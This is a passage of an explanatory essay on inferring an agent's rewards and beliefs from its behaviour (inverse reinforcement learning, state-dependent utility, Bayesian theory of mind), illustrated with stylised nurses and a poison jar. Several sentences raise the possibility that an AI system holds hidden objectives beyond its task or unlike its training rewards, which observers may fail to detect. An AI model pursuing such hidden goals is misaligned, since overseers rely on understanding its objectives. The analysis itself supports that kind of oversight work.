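
Amin and Singh think this much control is unrealistic, so they also consider an experimenter who must choose from a limited list of environments. Their second algorithm keeps track of all the reward functions that fit the behaviour so far. For each environment on the list, it finds the result that would rule out the fewest of these candidates, then picks the environment where that number is highest. Looking only one step ahead works well because an environment never rules out more candidates later than it would have earlier. The algorithm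 therefore needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible plan.

They tested it on a simulated agent in a grid of 100 squares, where the experimenter could build walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. After watching the agent in a single maze, the observer misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5, even with the best of 100 random mazes. After 25 mazes chosen by the algorithm, the average error was 0.27, against 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. An observer whose error is 0.97 could still mistake a square worth 1 for a worthless one. However, the simulated agent planned perfectly, as the method assumes.

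A psychologist can rebuild a maze for a mouse or offer people choices between small sums of money, but nobody can offer a nurse a series of gambles with real patients. AI systems are easier to experiment on because whoever runs one can put copies of it into any number of simulated environments, even after deployment. An outsider who has only the logs cannot run these experiments. In every case, the inference requires the agent to keep the same reward function across environments.

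### Two records of a noisy agent

An observer usually needs to see a noisily rational agent in only two environments to narrow down its reward function. Both nurses gave the original drug to 88 per cent of patients, or odds of about 7.4 to 1. The natural logarithm of those odds is 2, which is how much more the nurses value giving the drug than leaving the patient alone. When the cure rate rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the logarithm rises to 6 for the first nurse and falls to −2 for the second. A cure has become 0.4 more likely and death 0.4 less likely, which changes the drug's value by 4 for the first nurse and by −4 for the second. So the first nurse values a cure at 4/0.4 = 10 more than a death, and the second values it at 10 less.

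Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. A single policy leaves one free number for each state, and a second policy leaves a second set of free numbers. But if the agent has the same reward function in both environments, the two sets have to agree on it, and this usually pins both of them down. The condition is that the following equation, where the tilde marks the second environment, holds for every state and action only if *w* or w̃ has the same value in all states:

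w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′), where the sums run over every next state s′

When the condition holds, at most one reward function fits both policies, apart from a constant added to every reward. The indifferent agent and the fussy agent show how this works. Each chose evenly between "stay" and "move" in states A and B, with a discount factor of 0.5, until "move" broke. After that, the fussy agent stayed in A 73.1 per cent of the time. An observer who has both records can reason as follows:

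1. While "move" worked, the agent in A chose evenly. Its reward for staying must therefore have exceeded its reward for moving by 0.5 × (v(B) − v(A)), to offset the difference in where the two actions led.
2. After the breakdown, both actions lead to the same place, so only the immediate rewards matter. The reward for staying in A exceeds the reward for moving by log(0.731/0.269), which is 1.
3. So v(B) − v(A) = 2.
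4. The choices in B give the same answer. If they had given another, no single reward function would have fitted both records.
5. Only v(A) is still unknown, and changing it adds the same amount to every reward.

If the agent had kept choosing evenly after the breakdown, step 2 would have given 0, and the observer would have concluded that the agent was indifferent. Step 4 adds a check that a single policy can't provide, because two policies together can contradict the assumption that the same reward function explains both.

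The two environments have to differ in a way that reveals the agent's preferences. If "move" had been broken in both records, the agent could not have got from A to B, and changing its discount factor would not have shown which state it preferred. The difference also has to be large enough. Cao and colleagues point out that small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward when the equations are close to having other solutions. If the improved drug cured 51 per cent of patients instead of 90, one nurse would give it 89 per cent of the time and the other 87 per cent, and the hospital would have to watch thousands of doses to tell the nurses apart.

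### More patience or less

The theorem also assumes that the reward for each action in each state is the same in both environments. This assumption fails for the agent that dislikes only the journey from A to B. That agent still chooses evenly after the breakdown, so the observer will wrongly conclude that it is indifferent. Other changes to where the actions lead won't reveal the mistake, because this agent's rewards differ from the indifferent agent's only by potential shaping.

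A change in the discount factor will expose the agent's dislike of the journey. If the agent stopped caring about the future altogether, it would stay in A 73.1 per cent of the time to avoid travelling. Changing the discount factor would also distinguish a nurse who wants a death from one who enjoys poisoning people. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.5, giving the poison is worth only 5 to the first nurse, who has to wait for the death, but still 9 to the second.

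Cao and colleagues tried this on a simulated problem with ten states, five actions and randomly generated rewards. Given the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were not the true ones. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the true rewards, up to a constant, from all six random starting points, with errors about a tenth as large. The program received exact policies, so the test does not show how well the method works with a limited record of behaviour.

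An observer can't change how patient a nurse is, but he could compare two people who differ in patience. Rawat and Rust cite work by Yao and colleagues (2024) showing that experts with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors, but only if they share a reward function. That assumption may be reasonable for two taxi drivers who both want to get passengers to the airport, but the method can't show whether one of two nurses is a murderer, because it assumes that they want the same thing. A developer can train a second AI system with another discount factor, but its objective might differ from that of the system already in use.

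Deadlines are a more practical way to vary how much the future matters. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues about agents whose rewards stop after a fixed number of steps. On the last step only the immediate reward counts, provided the observer knows what, if anything, the agent receives at the end. Each earlier step adds one more future step for the agent to consider. The fussy agent in A stays 73.1 per cent of the time on its last step but is equally likely to stay or leave one step earlier. The observer can infer that the chance to spend the last step in B was worth an extra 1 to the agent, or 2 before discounting, the same answer as from the breakdown.

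For this to work in general, the agent must be able to reach every state before the deadline, and different sequences of actions must divide its time between the states in sufficiently different ways. If each action always has the same result in a given state and the agent can stay in its starting state, a deadline one step longer than the quickest route to the most distant state is enough. The observer also has to watch many runs, because each one ends.

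Many people and AI systems work to deadlines, so suitable records may already exist. But a deadline helps only if the agent doesn't care what happens afterwards. For example, the end of a nurse's shift doesn't help if she wants her patient dead by the morning. An AI system may also have an objective that extends beyond its current task, and whether it does is one of the things an observer would most like to know.

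### Assuming part of the answer

An observer who cannot vary anything may still be able to rule out some reward functions in advance, for example by making the common assumption that reward depends on the state and not on the action. The agent then chooses between actions only because of the states they lead to, so how often it chooses each action shows how it ranks those states. An agent that chose evenly between "stay" and "move" must value A and B equally, which rules out the fussy agent without any breakdown.

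Cao and colleagues work out when this assumption is enough to identify the reward. In an environment without chance, call two states linked if the agent can reach either from the same state by choosing different actions. The observer can compare linked states directly and others through a chain of links. If chains connect all the states, the reward is fixed up to a constant. Otherwise, many different rewards fit the behaviour.

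Suppose a nurse alternates between day and night shifts whatever she does. She never chooses between a day and a night, so no chain connects them. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to her reward for every day and subtracting 10 for every night leaves her behaviour unchanged, because the loss of 10 on the following night is discounted to 9 and cancels the day's gain. An observer therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether she likes working days.

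The assumption that actions carry no reward can be only partly tested. Some policies fit no reward function of this kind, so observing one shows that the assumption is false. But an observer who makes this assumption will conclude that a nurse who enjoys poisoning wants the patient to die, and that explanation will fit the nurse's behaviour perfectly.

Economists more often pick one action in each state, called the anchor action, and assume that they know its reward. For example, they might assume that a company earns nothing from a market it stays out of. The assumption supplies the one equation per state that was missing. According to Rawat and Rust, the observer can then calculate the anchor's value from its reward and how often the agent chooses it, use the frequencies of the other actions to find their values, and subtract the discounted future value to get their rewards.

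Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If the anchor is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too. The model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but its forecasts for other environments may fail. Suppose an observer of the fussy agent assumes that staying is worth 0 in both A and B. From the agent's even choices, he will calculate that moving is also worth 0 and expect the agent to go on choosing evenly when "move" breaks. In fact, staying is worth 1 more to the agent in B than in A, so his forecast for the broken "move" is wrong by 23 percentage points in each state.

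An anchor is most believable when it can be checked against accounts, as with a firm's costs and income. It is harder to find one for a nurse, because doing nothing doesn't necessarily have zero reward. A nurse who enjoys watching a patient suffer may find doing nothing rewarding. Developers know what rewards an AI system received in training, but using those as anchors assumes that the system has adopted them as its objective.

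### Forecasts that need no unique reward

Some forecasts do not require knowing the true reward function. Rawat and Rust report that Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) have shown that an observer can answer some questions about changed circumstances from behaviour alone, although the answers to others depend heavily on what the observer assumes.

An observer can forecast how an agent will respond to a known addition to its reward if the rest of the environment stays the same. Suppose that the hospital penalises each use of the original drug, and that the penalty reduces either nurse's reward by 1 unit. The drug's value falls from 5 to 4 for both nurses, and both will now give it to 73 per cent of patients instead of 88. The hospital can predict this without knowing which of them wants cures. The same penalty would also have equal effects on the nurse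 who wants a death and the nurse who enjoys poisoning, because potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged whatever other rewards are present. But the hospital has to know how much the penalty matters to the nurse, on the same scale as her other rewards.

This is encouraging for anyone who only wants to deter harm, because penalties, bonuses and rules can be applied to both people and AI systems. Their effects do not depend on the part of the reward function that behaviour leaves undetermined. But the effects of introducing a new drug can depend on that part, because the drug changes what the nurse's actions lead to.

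### Averaging the candidates

For changes of that sort, an observer with no further evidence can keep every reward function that fits and look for a policy that does reasonably well across them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways for a machine to carry an expert's behaviour into a new environment. It can pick any reward function that fits and treat it as the right one, which they consider too optimistic. It can guard against the worst candidate, which may be too cautious and is usually hard to compute. Or it can do as well as possible on average across the candidates, which they recommend.

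Averaging over the candidate reward functions is simple because a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the individual rewards. The policy that does best on average across the candidates is therefore also the best policy for their average, the centroid. The hard part is deciding how much weight to give each candidate. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to all reward functions with values between −1 and 1 can make some policies more probable than others before the observer has seen anything. They remove this bias by limiting how much states and actions can be worth to the agent, instead of limiting the rewards themselves.

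The centroid then has a short formula, up to scale and an added constant, for each of the three usual models of behaviour. If the expert plans perfectly, the centroid is 1 for the action the expert took in each state it visited and 0 for the others. For the maximum entropy agent, it is the logarithm of the action's probability, log π(a | s). For the agent in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the action's probability to that of the most probable action in the same state. An observer can estimate all three from demonstrations alone, without knowing where the actions lead. If the model of behaviour is correct, the best policy for the centroid is also a best policy for the expert's true reward in the original environment.

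The centroid does less well in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli ran small simulations on a grid of 100 squares, with an expert that moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new version of the grid, every arrow moved the agent the opposite way. Under the policy based on the centroid, the agent tried to repeat the arrows the expert had chosen in the squares it had visited, much as it did under a policy built purely to mimic the expert. An expert that wanted to reach the square where it had stopped would have chosen the opposite arrows in the new grid.

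This follows from the formulas, which reward an action because the expert took it, whatever it now leads to. The centroid for the maximum entropy agent is the short-sighted reward function you get by setting every free number v to zero. Averaging is a defensible choice for a machine that has to act and can't find out more, but an observer learns little from the average about what the expert wanted.

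Averaging the rewards can also hide the disagreement that matters most. If the pharmacist thinks his two nurses are equally likely to be on duty and averages their rewards, a cure and a death are each worth 5. The drug is then worth 5 whatever it does to patients, and leaving them alone is worth 3, so he would conclude that the nurse should have the drug even if the next batch killed nine patients in ten.

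## Can behaviour alone separate a false belief from a bad objective?

The pharmacist knew that both nurses were right about the drugs, so he only had to find out what they wanted. An observer who doesn't know what an agent believes has a harder problem, because one agent's false belief can lead to the same choices as another agent's bad objective.

### Two nurses and an unlabelled jar

Suppose a patient is gravely ill, and the powder in an unlabelled jar is either poison or the medicine that would cure him. Two nurses might treat him, and each assigns a value of 0 to withholding the powder. The mistaken nurse is fairly sure it is medicine and would hate to poison anyone. The callous nurse thinks it is probably poison, but she doesn't much mind a death and badly wants the credit for a cure.

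| | Mistaken nurse | Callous nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the jar holds poison | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Value of giving poison | −20 | −2.22 |
| Value of giving medicine | 5 | 45 |
| Expected value of giving the powder | 0.1 × −20 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.9 × −2.22 + 0.1 × 45 = 2.5 |

Both nurses give the powder, since 2.5 is better than 0. If the jar holds poison, the patient dies whichever nurse gives it. One nurse has made an honest mistake, while the other has accepted what she thought was a nine-in-ten chance of killing him.

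These figures are only an illustration, but you can build such a pair from any agent by choosing a positive number k(s) for each state *s*, multiplying the agent's probability for that state by k(s), and dividing the value of every outcome in that state by k(s). In this example, k is 9 for poison and 1/9 for medicine. Expected value depends only on probability times value, so the two changes cancel. For both nurses, poison contributes −2 and medicine 4.5. If the new probabilities don't sum to 1, dividing them all by their total multiplies every option's expected value by the same positive amount, so the ranking stays the same.

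New evidence doesn't separate the nurses either. Suppose the powder has a bitter smell, which is three times as likely if it is poison:

1. By Bayes' rule, each nurse triples the weight she gives to poison relative to medicine.
2. Poison now contributes −6 for each nurse, against 4.5 for medicine.
3. The total is negative, so both nurses put the jar down.

The mistaken nurse's probability of poison has risen from 10 to 25 per cent, and the callous nurse's from 90 to 96 per cent. If the smell had been only twice as likely with poison, the contributions would have been −4 and 4.5, and both nurses would have gone ahead. The same cancellation happens with any evidence about the jar, however strong.

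### Would she do it if she knew?

When someone does harm, people often ask whether she would have done it if she had known the facts. Suppose a third nurse is malicious. She also thinks the jar holds poison with probability 0.9, but she values giving poison at 3 and giving medicine at −2. Her expected value is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 2, which is again 2.5, so she gives the powder too. She still gives it if someone tells her it is certainly poison, but leaves it in the jar if someone tells her it is medicine.

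The mistaken nurse does the opposite in both cases. No choice of k could make the malicious nurse act the same way, because dividing by a positive number never turns a gain into a loss. The question can therefore be used to identify a nurse who wants to poison the patient, as long as she believes what she is told and doesn't suspect a test.

Telling the callous nurse what the jar holds can't expose her. She values giving poison at −2.22, so once she knows the powder is poison, she withholds it, just as the mistaken nurse does. Her fault is that she is willing to run a large risk of killing someone, and telling her the truth removes that risk.

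The difference would matter if the hospital introduced a drug that everyone knows cures half of those who take it and kills the rest. The mistaken nurse would value giving it at 0.5 × −20 + 0.5 × 5 = −7.5 and refuse. The callous nurse would value it at about 21 and give it. The observer can tell them apart by this choice because he knows what both believe about the drug, but he also has to assume that a death matters as much to each nurse here as it did with the jar. A nurse who expects the pharmacy to take the blame for an unlabelled jar may mind a death from it less than a death from a drug she knew was dangerous.

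### What bets reveal

Economists call the general problem state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of an outcome may depend on the true state of the world. It complicates the standard account of how choices reveal beliefs, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage's agent chooses between acts, each assigning a consequence to every state. If her choices satisfy his axioms, they determine a single set of probabilities and fix her utilities except for their scale and zero point.

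Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, traces this uniqueness to Savage's convention that a consequence which is the same in every state is equally valuable in every state. The axioms don't imply this, and no choice could refute it. Karni concludes that even if a person has definite beliefs and obeys every axiom, nobody can test whether the probabilities Savage's method assigns to her are the ones she holds.

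For example, an observer could offer each nurse a choice between £10 if the jar holds medicine and £10 if it holds poison. If £10 is always worth 10 to both of them, the mistaken nurse will bet on medicine and the callous nurse on poison. But if the callous nurse values money nine times as much as her colleague does when the jar holds medicine, and one ninth as much when it holds poison, she will bet on medicine too. Her expected value is 0.1 × 90 = 9 for that bet and 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1 for the other. An observer who assumes that money has a constant value will conclude that she shares the mistaken nurse's belief.

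Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1990, with an example about dollars and yen, that the observer's answer can depend on the prize he uses. In a simplified version, a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar in the first case and one that pays a dollar in the second. An observer who thinks that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude that she considers them equally likely. But she will pay twice as much for a bet that pays 100 yen in the first case as for one that pays 100 yen in the second, because yen will buy twice as many dollars in the first case. An observer who thinks that a yen is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude that she considers the first case twice as likely. Both conclusions fit all her bets, so the bets alone can't show which observer is right.

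Some prizes make the assumption easier to accept. Suppose that climbing a flight of stairs costs each nurse 1 unit of value, whatever is in the jar. The observer could then proceed as follows:

1. Tell the nurse that the jar holds poison, and find out how many flights she would climb to avoid having to give it. The mistaken nurse would climb 20 and the callous nurse two.
2. Tell her that it holds medicine, and find out how many she would climb to be able to give it. The mistaken nurse would climb five and the callous nurse 45.
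3. Tell her nothing, and find out the same. Both nurses would climb two, and would be indifferent at two and a half.
4. Solve for the probability *p* that makes these answers consistent. For the mistaken nurse, −20*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 2.5, so *p* is 0.1. The same calculation for the callous nurse, using the exact values, gives 0.9.

Anyone who argues that the mistaken nurse really shares the callous nurse's belief must claim that she finds stairs 81 times more tiring when the jar holds medicine than when it holds poison. That is implausible, so we can tell the nurses apart with the modest assumption that the jar's contents don't affect so greatly how tiring the stairs are. In practice, though, an ordinary record of what a nurse did won't contain the comparisons needed to do this.

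If the nurses are noisily rational, the frequency of their errors could also tell them apart. With the amount of noise, σ, set to 1, a callous nurse who knew the powder was poison would still give it about 10 per cent of the time, while the mistaken nurse, once she knew, would give it about once in 500 million times. But this works only if the noise stays the same whatever the nurse has been told, and most people take more care with a jar once they know it holds poison.

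### Changing the odds

Another way to recover beliefs is to look at choices that change the probabilities. The economist Jacques Drèze began this work in 1961. According to Karni, Drèze allowed for people who would rather learn the result of a lottery before the state of the world is settled, and took this preference to suggest that they think they can influence the state.

Karni's own theory combines such influence with bets. A person might diet to reduce her risk of heart disease and also choose a health insurance policy, which pays out if she falls ill. Suppose the mistaken nurse can ask the pharmacy to refill the jar, and thinks this would cut the chance of poison from 10 to 5 per cent. An observer could compare the bets she would accept with and without a refill, and learn that the refill halves the weight she gives to money paid if the jar holds poison. The refill also raises the weight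 she gives to money paid if the jar holds medicine, by a factor of 0.95/0.9, or about 1.056.

Her probabilities must sum to 1 both before and after the refill. If *p* is her original probability of poison, then 0.5*p* + 1.056(1 − *p*) = 1, which gives *p* = 0.1. The callous nurse's 0.9 works before the refill, but afterwards the sum would be only 0.56. So the observer can no longer multiply probabilities by any k he likes. Karni proves that beliefs are unique in his theory only when the agent's actions change the odds in this way.

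To apply the theory, an observer must know how the person ranks a very wide range of plans, each combining an action with a bet for every piece of information she might receive. The theory also assumes that new information changes her beliefs but not her tastes. It does not help interpret the nurse's original choice, because giving a powder does not change what the powder is.

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, use hypothetical odds instead. The observer asks what the person would prefer if the states had specified probabilities, and requires the answers to be consistent with her actual preferences. If both nurses supposed that the jar was equally likely to hold poison or medicine, the mistaken nurse would withhold the powder and the callous nurse would give it. Showing them evidence is different, because a smell strong enough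 to raise the mistaken nurse's probability of poison to 50 per cent would raise the callous nurse's to 99 per cent, and both would withhold the powder.

However, the observer has to pick the hypothetical odds, and the choice is arbitrary. Karni and Philippe Mongin point out in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* that the method therefore does not guarantee a unique answer about what the person believes. They develop an earlier system, by Karni and Schmeidler, that does, but its probabilities may disagree with those from the standard method in cases where both apply. Both this system and the one with hypothetical odds also use more than behaviour. The observer can't see what a nurse would choose if she held different beliefs, so he has to rely on what she says she would do.

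### Rotating beliefs into desires

In Savage's theory, states have probabilities and consequences have values. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, using mathematics by Ethan Bolker, proposed a theory in which every proposition has both a probability and a value, called its desirability. This includes propositions about what the agent will do. The desirability of "I give the powder" is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities.

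The agent's preferences don't determine a single set of probabilities in this theory either. An observer can multiply the probability of each proposition by *c*V + *d*, where V is its desirability and *c* and *d* are fixed numbers, and divide its desirability by the same amount. The preference ranking stays the same as long as *d* and every multiplier are positive. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that two probability functions on an infinite set of propositions must be identical if they rank every proposition in the same order. So two different probability functions that fit the same preferences must rank at least one pair of propositions differently by likelihood.

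Abram Demski's essay *Probability is real and value is complex* (2018) gives a geometrical picture of this, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Demski draws each event as an arrow from a fixed point. The arrow's horizontal length is the event's probability, and its height is the probability times the desirability, so its slope is the desirability. He draws "one or the other" for two events that can't both happen by laying their arrows end to end. Rotating all the arrows together changes the probabilities and desirabilities but, within limits, doesn't change the order of the events by desirability. He builds on *Bayesian utility*, a 2009 post in which Vladimir Nesov wrote expected utility as one probability measure divided by another, which puts probability and utility "on equal footing".

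Suppose that the mistaken nurse has not yet decided what to do and thinks that she is as likely to give the powder as to withhold it. Setting *c* to −0.25 and *d* to 1.3125 produces another nurse with the same preferences:

| Event | Mistaken nurse's probability | Mistaken nurse's desirability | New nurse's probability | New nurse's desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gives poison | 5% | −20 | 31.6% | −3.17 |
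| She gives medicine | 45% | 5 | 2.8% | 80 |
| She withholds the powder | 50% | 0 | 65.6% | 0 |

The new nurse also prefers to give the powder. But she thinks there is a 92 per cent chance that it is poison if she gives it and only a 10 per cent chance if she withholds it, even though the jar's contents were settled before she came on duty.

Demski finds the same oddity in an example about a traveller choosing between two paths. In one possible world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In the other, the right path is mildly better. At first, the traveller believes his choice is no evidence about which world he is in. After a rotation, going left becomes evidence that he is in the world where he should have gone right. He still goes left, because the stakes in the world with the golden city have grown to compensate. Demski accepts this as a counterintuitive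 consequence of the theory.

An observer could reasonably dismiss the new nurse because people don't usually think a jar's contents depend on whether they open it. The callous nurse has no such belief, so the observer has more reason to worry in Savage's framework. The rotation is also limited by how good or bad events can be. With the values of *c* and *d* used here, any event with a desirability above 5.25 would have a negative probability. If some events are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad, no rotation is possible and the probabilities are unique.

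Demski concludes that probability and utility seem meaningless in isolation, and that it is more natural to think of a probability as how much an agent cares about what happens in a possible world. The mathematics does not require this conclusion, because a nurse may have a definite opinion about a jar even if nobody could work it out from her preferences. Demski also acknowledges that the theory requires an agent to have a preference between any two events, including events it cannot affect, which he says might be "a little absurd".

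A reader of the essay gives a more familiar example from finance. If a contract that pays £1 in a market crash sells for 20p, traders may think a crash has a 20 per cent chance, or they may think it has a 10 per cent chance and that money will be worth a little over twice as much to them if it happens. Both explanations give the same price.

### Beliefs about where actions lead

When an agent makes a series of choices, its beliefs include what it thinks each action will lead to. In an MDP with ten states and two actions, the policy supplies only ten free numbers, while the reward function has 20 and the agent's beliefs about the results of its actions have 180. Each of the 20 combinations of state and action adds nine free numbers to those beliefs, because the probabilities of the ten possible next states must sum to one.

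Rawat and Rust start their identification argument from the fact that a noisily rational agent's policy reveals only the differences between its Q-values. Each difference combines immediate reward with the future reward the agent expects, so an observer can attribute the difference to either.

Suppose a driver takes the bridge to work on 12 per cent of days and the tunnel on the rest. With σ at 1, the tunnel is worth 2 more to her than the bridge. If each minute of travel lowers a route's value to her by 1, she may think the bridge takes two minutes longer. She may instead think the routes take equally long but dislike heights as much as two extra minutes of travel. Or she may think the bridge is five minutes quicker but dislike heights as much as seven extra minutes of travel.

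Cao and colleagues intended their formula for an observer who knows the transition probabilities, but it works with any probabilities the observer inserts. Whatever beliefs about them the observer attributes to the agent, however absurd, some reward function makes the observed policy optimal for an agent with those beliefs. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the attributed beliefs are right, and the observer needs some other assumption to identify them.

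### Assuming that the agent's beliefs are true

Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs are true. In the example with ten states, this assumption removes all 180 unknown beliefs, because the observer can estimate the true probabilities from the record. Rawat and Rust call it "a strong identifying assumption".

This assumption is sensible for someone who has made the same decision many times and seen the results. Harold Zurcher had looked after buses for years and presumably knew how quickly they accumulated miles. The assumption is less safe for rare events, including many serious harms, because people have little chance to learn about them from experience.

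Assuming rational expectations also rules out the first explanation for any harm, that the agent was mistaken. Suppose that nine in ten of the unlabelled jars on the ward hold poison and that the mistaken nurse doesn't know this. An observer who assumes rational expectations will take her to believe that the chance of poison is 90 per cent. If he knows that she values a cure at 5, he can explain why she gave the powder only by supposing that she values a death at more than −0.56. In fact she values it at −20, so he greatly underestimates how much she minds poisoning a patient. If he also assumes that she plans well, he must attribute any harm she does to her objective or to bad luck.

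Some methods rely on this assumption implicitly. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read serialised fiction one episode at a time. To decide whether to go on to the next episode, each reader needs some expectation of what it will be like. Nobody knows how to specify or estimate that expectation, so researchers use methods that rely instead on the record of which episode actually followed which. But this treats readers as expecting, on average, what they got. If readers are always too hopeful about the next episode, such a method will overestimate how much they enjoy the episodes.

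The opposite assumption is that the observer knows the reward function, as in chess, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. An observer who assumes that an agent has a good objective and plans well will blame every harm on a false belief or on luck. Knowing the reward function also leaves much more to infer than knowing the agent's beliefs would. In the example with ten states, the observer would still have to infer 180 unknown beliefs from only ten numbers in the policy, which is why the study of tennis servers also had to restrict the form their beliefs could take.

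### Asking the agent

The economist Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that researchers should ask people what they expect instead of assuming it. For example, researchers can ask a respondent for the percentage chance that she will lose her job within a year, then use her answer when inferring her preferences from her choices.

This could settle the question about the nurses if both told the truth. The mistaken nurse would say she thought the chance of poison was 10 per cent. But the callous nurse would have good reason to say the same, at least after the patient had died. Her answer would be stronger evidence if someone had recorded it beforehand, when she had less reason to lie.

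Researchers sometimes encourage honest answers by paying people more when their stated probabilities prove accurate. But such a payment is a bet, so the best answer depends on how much the person values money in each outcome. If the callous nurse values money nine times as much when the jar holds medicine and one ninth as much when it holds poison, she can expect the most value from reporting a 10 per cent chance of poison. Paying for accuracy therefore again relies on the assumption that money has a constant value.

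### Interpreting people charitably

Donald Davidson studied how to interpret a speaker whose language nobody else knows. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts as true, but whether the speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes, just as a choice depends on both beliefs and objectives. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and consistent. In one of his examples, a companion watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar kind of boat. If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently. But he may have made a mistake about the boat, and Davidson thought that interpreters have to weigh such possibilities all the time.

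Charity is a weaker assumption than rational expectations, because it allows the agent to be wrong about some things. It rules out many of the absurd beliefs that fit a policy equally well, such as a driver's belief that every road in the city leads to the sea. But Davidson extended it to values as well, writing in *Mental Events* (1970) that an interpreter tries to find the other person "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. When a nurse has poisoned a patient, and not through a slip of the hand or bad luck, the observer has to give up either the assumption that her beliefs were true or the assumption that her values were good. The principle gives him no basis for choosing between them.

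He can at least ask which explanation requires him to change less of what else he believes about her. If she has always been careful with other patients and someone swapped the labels that morning, a false belief about one jar explains the death, and the swap explains the false belief. If nobody touched the labels and she used the same jar correctly the day before, he would also have to explain how she came to hold the false belief.

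## How well do methods that infer beliefs and goals together work?

An observer deciding whether a nurse was mistaken or malicious compares how well each explanation fits what he knows about her. Bayesian inverse planning makes this comparison using probabilities. Like Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL, it starts with a prior and updates it after each action, but it assigns a probability to every combination of a goal and a set of beliefs.

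### A student looks for lunch

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested the method with stories about food trucks. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican truck sometimes come to a campus with only two parking spots. A hungry student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot, while a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Although the Mexican truck never appears, people who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot.

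A simplified calculation leads to the same conclusion:

1. List the possible goals. The student can rank the three trucks in six ways.
2. List the possible beliefs. He may expect the far spot to hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. That makes 18 combinations of goal and belief, and if the observer has no reason to favour any of them, each starts at about 6 per cent.
3. Work out how probable each combination makes the first action. Suppose the student does the sensible thing 90 per cent of the time. Walking past the Korean truck is sensible only if he expects to find a truck he likes better. Six combinations meet this condition, and each rises to 14 per cent.
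4. Do the same for the second action. He has now seen the Lebanese truck, so turning back is sensible only if he prefers Korean food. Of the six combinations, only one makes this sensible too: he ranks the trucks Mexican, Korean, Lebanese and expected the Mexican one. It rises to 40 per cent, and no other exceeds 5 per cent.

If the student did the sensible thing 99 per cent of the time, the same walk would make the observer 88 per cent sure.

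Baker and colleagues use a more detailed model. The student's beliefs are probabilities, his desires are numbers, and each step takes him a little effort. He chooses by the softmax formula and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule as more of the campus comes into view. The model assumes that he notices everything in his line of sight and that his desires don't change during the walk.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) also lists every combination of a goal and a starting situation and weights each by how probable it makes the agent's actions. But it assumes that the agent knows its surroundings perfectly, so it can't attribute a harm to a false belief.

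### Agreement with human judges

In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, 16 people watched 73 short animations and rated how much the agent liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. Their average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Two simpler models matched people's desire ratings less well. One assumed that the agent always knew where the trucks were. Its correlation with the belief ratings was about zero, as expected, but its correlation with the desire ratings also fell, to 0.72. An observer who ignores false beliefs therefore gets desires wrong as well, at least by the standard of other people's judgments. The other model used only the direction of the agent's movements and did not represent beliefs or desires. Its correlation with the belief ratings was 0.77, about the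 same as the full model's, but its correlation with the desire ratings was only 0.62.

These results are good evidence about how people interpret one another. They can't show that the interpretations are true, because the agent was a triangle on a screen, with no beliefs or desires. Baker and colleagues left out five animations that made no sense as the behaviour of a rational agent, and they acknowledge that people may overestimate how rational others are. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) reports that most earlier work on such models had not tested them on real human behaviour.

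### What the list leaves out

The student's walk has a single best explanation partly because the list of goals is short. If the observer added a seventh goal, to have a stroll and then eat Korean food, both actions would make sense whatever the student expected to find behind the building. If every combination again started with the same probability, the stroll would get 55 per cent and the explanation involving the Mexican truck would drop to 18 per cent. Most observers would give the stroll a lower starting probability, but they would not have learned to do so from watching him walk.

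The observer also has to know what the student saw. If he was looking at his phone and never noticed the Lebanese truck, the observer can't infer from his turning back whether he likes Lebanese food.

Even with a short list and a clear view, it is easier to infer from the walk which truck the student preferred than how strongly, because a small chance of a much better lunch can justify the same detour as a large chance of a slightly better one. Baker and colleagues' model still produces a definite estimate because it starts with probabilities spread roughly evenly over a grid of possible beliefs and desires, then averages over the combinations that fit the walk.

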